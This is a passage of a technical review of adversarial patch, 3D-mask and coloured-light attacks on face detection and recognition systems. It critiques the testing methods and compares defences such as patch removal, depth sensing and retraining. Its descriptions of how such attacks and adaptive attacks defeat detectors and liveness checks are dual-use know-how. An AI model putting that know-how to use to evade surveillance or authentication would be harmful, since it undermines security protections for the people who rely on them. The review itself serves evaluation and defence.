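The researchers used a blank screen and a screen of random noise as controls, and their tests on image files show why each target needs its own controls. They computed a patch on one detector, YOLOv2, and tried it on others, including DETR. The table gives each detector's average precision as a percentage of its result on unpatched pictures.

| Patch | YOLOv2 | DETR |
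|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Random | 92.2 | 77.7 |
| Computed on YOLOv2 | 22.2 | 48.9 |

The random patch produced a tenth of the drop that the computed patch did on YOLOv2, and 44% on DETR. Someone who assumed that covering had the same effect on DETR as on YOLOv2 would attribute too much of the drop on DETR to the pattern.

Bagley and colleagues also physically tested their patches on detectors they had not used to compute them. They acknowledge that the patches transferred poorly but give no figures, writing only that the results were "not good enough to be reported". Those figures would matter most to someone assessing a commercial product. If other researchers also leave out poor results, the published success rates for physical black-box attacks are too high on average.

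A test on a phone or an app could combine these controls with a larger group of real people, because cardboard faces don't blink or talk as people do. For example, 20 people might each make ten attempts with a bare face, ten with a random patch and ten with the adversarial patch, in random order, for a total of 600 attempts per product. The evaluators would record beforehand how long an attempt lasts, how far away the person stands and which sign counts as a missed face. They would report every attempt, including any in which the app crashed or a patch came loose.

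The main result would be the difference between the two kinds of patch. The bare-face attempts would show whether the app was working properly on that day and in that light.

Evaluators also need to record the exact phone, the app and operating system versions, and the date, and to turn off automatic updates during the test. The date matters because a company can change software on its servers without updating the app.

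After an update, the old result applies only to the old version, so testers would have to repeat the whole test, including the controls. If the repeat has few attempts, a chance difference may make it look as though the developer has fixed the weakness. For example, an adversarial patch might work in 18 of 20 attempts before an update and 12 of 20 afterwards. With 30 successes in 40 attempts overall, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time even if the update made no difference.

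### Product tests of face recognition

An attempt to pass as someone else gives a clearer result than an attempt to avoid detection. A fault at any stage of the system counts against an impersonation attempt, but a fault at a later stage can make an attempt to avoid detection look successful.

*Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of AT3D, the attack that uses a 3D-printed surface worn on the face, on 50 pairs of people. In each pair, an attacker tried to impersonate a victim. The paper lists seven earlier methods, each tested physically between three and 30 times. Even three successes in three tests would give a Wilson interval of 44% to 100% for the success rate.

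They used a different measure for each kind of target:

| Target | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three recognition services | Average similarity to the victim | Rose from 8.5–24.1% to 74.9–84.2% |
| Four liveness services | Pairs that passed | 41 to 48 of 50 |
| Two phones and two access systems | Pairs that passed both recognition and liveness checks | 23 of 50, 6 of 10, 7 of 10 and 3 of 10 |

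The attack looks stronger in the first two rows than in the last. A high average similarity doesn't show how many pairs exceeded a service's threshold for a match, and an impostor who passes a liveness check still fails if the system doesn't find a match. The complete devices, some of which may also use depth or infrared sensors, accepted between 30% and 70% of the attackers. These results are the most informative because the device itself made the decision.

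They are also the least precise. The researchers could load victims' details in batches into only one of the four devices, so they tried ten randomly chosen pairs on each of the others. The interval for 3 of 10 (11% to 60%) overlaps the one for 7 of 10 (40% to 89%), so the test doesn't establish that one device is safer than the other.

The main results compare attackers with and without the print, but don't include an unoptimised print of the victim's features. Such a print would serve as a control, as a random patch does, and would show how much of the effect came from simply wearing part of the victim's face. Yang, Liu and colleagues also withhold the manufacturers' names, which protects users but prevents others from repeating the test on the same devices.

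### The March 2026 test with a phone screen

*From Pixels to Reality* describes an attack that aims to stop a camera from recognising an enrolled user. The user holds a phone near their mouth with an adversarial patch on its screen. The researchers made five patches for each of five volunteers with each of five methods, and tried every patch five times on a commercial camera that the paper doesn't name.

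An attempt counted as a success if the camera gave an identity other than the volunteer's. One version of the new method succeeded in 56% of cases and another in 48%, compared with 24% to 28% for three earlier methods. The researchers also measured the camera's average confidence that a face was present. Higher confidence was better, because they wanted recognition to fail while detection still worked. A patch that hid the face completely would do badly on this measure but well in Ma and colleagues' tests.

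The researchers tested each method on five people, with five patches per person, and tried each patch five times, for a total of 125 trials per method. The published formula for the success rate counts trials, but all five rates are multiples of 4%, as expected if the researchers had counted each of the 25 patches once. If they did, the two versions of the new method differ by only two patches. The uncertainty would also be larger, since a rate of 56% has an interval from 37% to 73% with 25 independent trials, compared with 47% to 64% with 125.

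The methods differ much less in their similarity scores from Face++, a commercial recognition service, than in their success rates on the camera. The better version of the new attack succeeded twice as often on the camera as the best earlier method, but it lowered the similarity between the clean and patched pictures only to 0.755, compared with 0.784 for the earlier method. Without the service's threshold for a match, these scores don't show whether either attack would have worked on Face++.

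The paper considers covering as an explanation. It reports that the camera still identified the person correctly with a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern, but gives no counts for these controls.

### AdvColor and the industry's view of threat

Cao, Zhu and colleagues tested AdvColor, a method that uses coloured light to try to pass off a printed photograph as a live person. They count an attack as successful only if the picture passes the liveness check, is of sufficient quality and matches the person in the photograph. On open models in the laboratory, printed photographs passed the liveness check 7% of the time in ordinary conditions and 96% under the best coloured light they tried. They report an 88% success rate across all three stages.

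That last figure depends on what they divided by. They first define it as the share of correct matches among pictures that had passed the first two stages, and then as the rate for the whole system. If, for example, 96 of 100 pictures passed the liveness check, 90 also passed the quality check and 80 of those matched, the figure would be 89% under the first definition and 80% under the second.

They then took 500 photographs under light of randomly chosen colours and tried them on the liveness models of two unnamed companies. The photographs fooled one model 10.6% of the time and the other 3.2%. One company's system often rejected pictures taken in coloured light before they reached its model, and these rejections were counted as failed attacks. An evaluator testing whether a patch hides a face might count the same event as a success if they saw only an error message.

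The fall from 96% to 10.6% doesn't show how much better protected the commercial products are, because the tests differed. In the laboratory, the researchers chose colours to suit the open model and reported the most favourable angle and distance. They had too little access to the companies' models to fit the colours, and they varied the angle and distance at random. They also don't report how the commercial models did on photographs in ordinary light, so some of the 10.6% may not be due to the colour.

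A success rate also does not measure how easily other people could repeat an attack. Cao, Zhu and colleagues asked 40 people who work in the industry to rate the threat from different kinds of attack. About 78% thought conspicuous changes, such as patches and coloured light, were more harmful in practice than changes too faint to see, and 98% thought they were easier to carry out. All the respondents agreed that cheap equipment makes an attack more threatening. Half said customers had already reported problems with visible attacks.

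The survey is small, with 40 respondents, and it measures opinion. The researchers recruited respondents through an online marketplace for paid tasks and showed them examples and results for each attack. AdvColor came out as the most threatening, and the researchers report that 96% of respondents also rated it the easiest to carry out. No whole number of people out of 40 gives 96%, so some may not have answered that question.

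Still, the answers suggest that researchers trying to make patches less visible may be working on a problem that product makers worry about less, especially where no guard is watching. Patches scored fairly high for threat but well below coloured light. Cao, Zhu and colleagues attribute the lower score to patches being hard to design and mass-produce.

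## Defences that remove the patch, sense depth or retrain the detector

A company whose product misses patched faces can have its software find and cover the patch, or alter the whole picture so that the pattern stops working. It can also train the detector on pictures of patched faces, or add a sensor that measures depth or infrared light. Ma and colleagues write that no well-known face detection system is designed to blur or remove patches, and they suggest versions of all these defences. They report trying to beat only one of them, the depth sensing in an iPhone's Face ID.

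*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on patch removal. It compares 11 defences on detectors for whole people.

### Finding the patch and covering it

Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) looks for small areas where the brightness changes sharply from pixel to pixel, as it does in many adversarial patches. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, designed it for image classifiers. The gradient in its name is the change in brightness across the picture, not the gradient of a model's score that attackers use. The program computes its size at every pixel:

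‖∇x‖ = √[(∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²]

where a and b are the horizontal and vertical directions. It rescales the results to a number g, which is 0 at the flattest pixel and 1 at the sharpest. It then divides the picture into overlapping windows of 15 × 15 pixels and selects those whose average g is above 0.1. In these windows, it darkens each pixel x:

T(x) = x · (1 − λg)

The factor λ sets the strength, and the program caps λg at 1. With λ at 2.3, a pixel with brightness 200 and g = 0.3 drops to 62, and any pixel with g above about 0.43 turns black.

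*NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) finds the patch with a second neural network, an ordinary object detector trained to report only adversarial patches. It was meant to find patches that look like natural pictures, such as a photograph of a dog, as well as obviously artificial ones.

Wu and colleagues assume that the harmful part of a pattern lies mostly in its fine detail. During training, they therefore also give the network a sharpened copy of each picture, in which the surroundings have strong fine detail too. They penalise differences between the network's internal responses to the original and the sharpened copy, so the network has to learn signs of a patch that remain when everything around it is sharp. When the network is in use, the program first blurs regions that it predicts will contain natural detail, which makes the patch stand out.

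### The 2025 comparison

Zheng and colleagues computed 94 patches with 13 attack methods and 11 object detectors, and pasted them into 94,000 pictures. Most of the patches were meant to hide people. The table gives the average precision for detecting people, with the results for patched pictures averaged over the 11 detectors.

| Defence | Patched pictures | Unpatched pictures | Time per picture |
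|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 92.7 | – |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 89.4 | 71 ms |
| PAD | 76.1 | 91.4 | about 30 s |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 92.7 | 459 ms |
| LGS | 71.6 | 86.6 | 832 ms |
| SAC | 60.9 | 92.7 | 44 ms |

*I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (2024) introduced NutNet, which learns to reconstruct only clean pictures and masks the parts of a picture that it reconstructs badly. NutNet had the best result on patched pictures and was among the fastest defences. NAPGuard did almost as well and had practically no effect on the result for unpatched pictures, whereas LGS lowered it by six points.

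The LGS in this table differs from the original. According to the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng and colleagues used LGS to find the patch but then filled the area in, as they did for the other defences. They explain that most attackers now include total variation when computing a patch, which makes it smoother, so darkening the sharpest pixels no longer removes enough of the pattern.

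As in the 2019 tests of universal patches, average precision depends on how the detector ranks its boxes, so a score of 76 doesn't mean that the detector found 76% of the people. The results could differ at the threshold an app uses. Zheng and colleagues also measured the attack success rate, and NutNet again performed best.

None of these times was measured on a phone. A camera that processes 30 frames a second has 33 milliseconds for each, so at the speeds in the table even SAC, the fastest defence, would be too slow to run on every frame. A payment app that needs only one good picture could wait half a second for NAPGuard, but could hardly wait half a minute for PAD. An app could save time by running the defence only when its detector finds no face, although the defence would then keep running whenever nobody is in view.

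How accurately a defence located patches was a poor predictor of how well it protected the detectors. NAPGuard located patches best, but NutNet protected the detectors better despite being only average at locating patches. LGS is a more extreme case, with an average precision of only 5.7 for locating patches in Wu and colleagues' own test on a mixture of patches. A defence may need to cover only part of a pattern to spoil it, and partial coverage doesn't count in a test that requires a close-fitting box.

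### Printed patches photographed with an iPhone

For the physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 types of patch and took 540 frames of them with an iPhone 16 Pro. They used five light levels, distances of three, six and nine metres, and angles from −90° to 90°. They ran the defences and an object detector on the frames afterwards, so they did not test Apple's own face detector.

LGS and NAPGuard removed the patch's effect in some examples. In the reported tests, defences that did well on pasted patches generally did well on printed ones. Most defences worked better in brighter light. They worked worst when the patch was within 30° of facing the camera, where average precision was 30–50% lower than at other angles.

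The exception was PAD, which was among the best defences against pasted patches but did worse than many others against printed ones. It found and removed the printed patches, but it also tended to mistake people for patches and paint over them, which kept the detector from finding them. PAD looks for regions that differ in meaning and appearance from their surroundings, which may be why it sometimes mistook a person against a plain background for a patch. In *PAD*, Jing and colleagues (2024) had reported notable improvements over earlier defences in their own digital and physical experiments.

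The physical test is small for the number of conditions it covers. It averages 18 frames per type of patch, but five light levels and three distances make 15 combinations before counting the different angles. Zheng and colleagues give the results for each defence only in a graph.

### Why the results may not carry over to faces

Faces also have many sharp edges, such as those of eyebrows, eyelids, glasses and beards. If LGS misclassified the eye region as a patch and painted it black, the defence itself could hide the face from the detector, as black bars over the eyes often did in the 2016 test on Facebook. PAD would be just as damaging if it mistakenly removed a whole face.

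Covering only the patch, however, would probably do little harm to detection. In Ma and colleagues' tests, random patches on the cheeks didn't hide a face, so a black rectangle in the same place should usually leave enough of the face visible for the detector to find it. The difficulty is covering the patch without covering the eyes or nose next to it.

Ma and colleagues' patches hid a face more easily when the wearer turned away, whereas the patches in the 2025 comparison hid people most easily from near the front, where the whole pattern is in view.

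Published tests of such defences on face detectors seem to be rare. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) cover image classification and object detection in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, and conclude that no single defence stops every attack on classifiers. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) covers software that checks whether two pictures show the same person, and reports that methods for spotting attacks on object recognition often fail when applied to it. Face detection is a different task, but this finding is a reason to test each defence on faces before relying on it.

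### Degrading or rebuilding the whole picture

Software can also weaken a patch without finding it first. Ma and colleagues suggest degrading every picture before it reaches the detector, because their attack works less well when the camera captures the patch poorly. They don't report testing this defence.

Naseer and colleagues tested several such treatments on an image classifier, with a patch that covered about 2% of the picture. The table shows how often the classifier gave the correct label.

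| Treatment | Without patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 11.0% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 74.4% | 18.1% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 70.0% | 45.0% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 60.3% | 53.1% |
| Gaussian blur | 61.8% | 59.5% |
| Median filter | 70.6% | 63.9% |
| LGS | 71.1% | 70.9% |

Light compression barely helped, and compression strong enough to help made the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. The median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, was a better compromise. Local gradients smoothing (LGS) did best because it alters only the areas it identifies as a possible patch.

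These treatments need little enough computation to run on a phone, but the patches in this test were full of fine noise. Ma and colleagues' patterns are designed to be smoother, so mild blurring would probably affect them less. Strong degradation can also hide the face from the detector, as heavy compression and blurring did for most faces in the Facebook test.

Ma and colleagues also suggest locating the patch and having a diffusion model, a type of image generator, redraw the skin beneath it, but they didn't test this either. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, DIFFender, which works similarly, took about 12 seconds per picture and raised average precision on patched pictures only to 56.2. Zheng and colleagues also found that simply filling the patch with black was generally effective, so a detector doesn't seem to need realistic skin. In a payment app, redrawn skin could also cause problems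 for face recognition, which would compare a partly invented face with the stored one.

### Training on patched pictures

Ma and colleagues also propose fine-tuning the face detector on pictures of people wearing adversarial patches. The developer would need time and pictures to do this, but the phone would do no extra work per frame because the network stays the same size. Ma and colleagues report no experiment, so it is unknown how many patched faces the retrained detector would find or whether it would miss more unpatched faces than before.

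The closest evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues, who retrained three networks that find patches on their own collection, then tested them on two types of patch left out of training. The table gives the average precision for detecting people before and after retraining.

| Patch left out of training | SAC | Adyolo | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCloak | 4.2 → 71.3 | 18.3 → 22.4 | 52.2 → 73.2 |
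| AdvTshirt | 34.3 → 64.5 | 8.2 → 37.5 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

All three improved, but Adyolo still gave little protection. The choice of training images also mattered. Retraining NAPGuard on Apricot, an older collection of 1,011 images, lowered its result on AdvCloak from 52.2 to 43.9.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a defence fails mainly on patches unlike those in its training data. They tested Wu and colleagues' assumption about fine detail and found that natural-looking patches differed little from others in this respect. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) also describes weakness against unfamiliar patches as a general fault of current defences. A face detector trained only on Ma and colleagues' patterns might therefore miss a new kind of pattern.

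### Depth and infrared

Face ID measures the shape of the face. According to Apple, the phone first confirms that an attentive face is present, then projects thousands of infrared dots and reads them to make a depth map. It also takes a flat infrared picture. Apple's older *FaceID Security Guide* gives the number of dots as more than 30,000.

The dots reveal depth because the projector and the camera sit slightly apart. A dot that lands on a near surface appears further to one side in the camera's picture than a dot that lands on a distant one. In the simplest arrangement, the shift is

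d = fb / Z

where b is the gap between projector and camera, Z is the distance to the surface, and f is the camera's focal length measured in pixels.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 25 millimetres and f is 600 pixels. A dot on a cheek 300 millimetres away shifts by 50 pixels, and a dot on the tip of the nose, 25 millimetres closer, shifts by about 54.5. Covering the cheek with a sheet of paper 0.1 millimetres thick changes the first dot's shift by less than 0.02 pixels. The dark and light parts of a printed pattern are at the same depth, so the pattern hardly alters the depth map, whatever it shows.

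A printed pattern could still show up in the infrared picture and make some dots fainter, because black toner often contains carbon, which absorbs infrared light. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* explains that the phone uses both the depth map and the infrared picture to compare the face with the stored one.

Ma and colleagues report that they could not "subvert" the iPhone's unlocking function with their patches. If they mean that they tried to stop the phone from recognising its owner, it still unlocked with the patches on. They don't describe what the phone did or how often they tried. They credit depth sensing, which is plausible, but other parts of Face ID may have helped. In *Facial matching security*, Apple writes that it trained the matching networks on infrared and depth images and designed Face ID to work with scarves, hats and glasses.

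The same patches did hide faces from the iPhone's ordinary camera app. That app looks for faces in a colour picture, while Face ID relies on infrared light and depth. An app that uses Face ID to confirm a payment therefore benefits from the depth sensor, but one that runs its own detector on the ordinary camera's picture may not.

Depth sensing needs a projector and an infrared camera, which a software update can't add. Ma and colleagues write that the expense has kept such systems from becoming widespread, though Apple has sold phones with Face ID since 2017. These systems also measure depth less precisely at a distance. In the example above, the nose and cheek differ by 4.5 pixels at 30 centimetres but by only about 0.04 at three metres, so a camera high on a wall would need a different kind of sensor.

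Ma and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, combining ordinary pictures with near-infrared or thermal ones and having the detector locate more than 20 points on a face instead of five. The extra points would help only if the detector used them to decide whether a face is present, since software that places the points after detection never runs on a missed face. Similarly, a second sensor protects against a patch only if it helps find the face. The temperature-screening camera in their tests had an infrared sensor, but used it only after the ordinary detector had found a face.

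### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows how a defence works can mount an adaptive attack, computing a pattern that gets past both the defence and the detector. Zheng and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence and found that such attacks can substantially bypass existing defences.

LGS was easy to evade because it detects sharp changes, and an attacker can optimise for a smoother pattern. Ma and colleagues' optimisation already includes a smoothness term to make the patches look better, so their patches may be partly adapted to LGS by accident. NAPGuard is a neural network, and an attacker can compute its gradients, so the researchers included its output in the attacker's loss.

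Naseer and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about LGS in 2018. Their attacker approximated the gradient through each defence and succeeded in 18% of cases against LGS, compared with 73% against JPEG compression and 88% with no defence. However, the patch covered only 2% of the picture and the attacker did not specifically try to make it smooth, so LGS may do worse against an attack designed to evade it.

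The same caution applies to PAD, which held up best among the defences that locate patches. Zheng and colleagues could not compute gradients through its large segmentation model, so they made the patch blend in with its surroundings instead. That attack is less direct, and a better one might succeed. Zmask and Jedi may have a sounder advantage because they look for properties that help a patch work, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch.

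Certified defences have a mathematical guarantee, but only for patches within a stated size and number. In a restricted test using one patch and the detector YOLOv3, two certified defences reached an average precision of about 69, compared with 87 for NutNet. One of them, ObjectSeeker, also becomes much slower as the number of patches rises, and Ma and colleagues' attack uses two.

Someone attacking a commercial product usually can't tell which defence it runs, if any. They could compute the pattern using public defences as well as public detectors and hope it transfers to the product, but Zheng and colleagues' adaptive attacks don't show how well that would work.

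### What the product does when it finds no face

If a payment app won't continue without detecting a face, it is protected even when its detector misses one. At worst, the owner has to take the patch off and try again.

This makes defence easier, because the app doesn't need to restore the face under the patch. It could use a patch finder such as NAPGuard only to decide when to ask the user to uncover their face, and a false alarm would delay the user by a few seconds.

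A surveillance camera has to recover the face or raise an alarm, because the person in front of it isn't asking for anything it could refuse and can keep walking. If the software records only the faces it finds, the operator gets no error message when it misses one.

A system could run a second detector for whole people and raise an alarm when it finds a person but no face. But people often look down or turn away. If 1,000 people passed in a day and 200 of them never showed their face clearly, the alarm for one person wearing a patch would be one of 201. An alarm for the patch itself would be more specific, although printed clothing and posters might set it off too.

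At an entrance, the operator can keep the gate shut until the software finds a face, which makes the camera work more like a payment app. The wearer then has to remove the patch to get in. An open street has no gate, so the operator there depends on the detector or on someone watching the footage.
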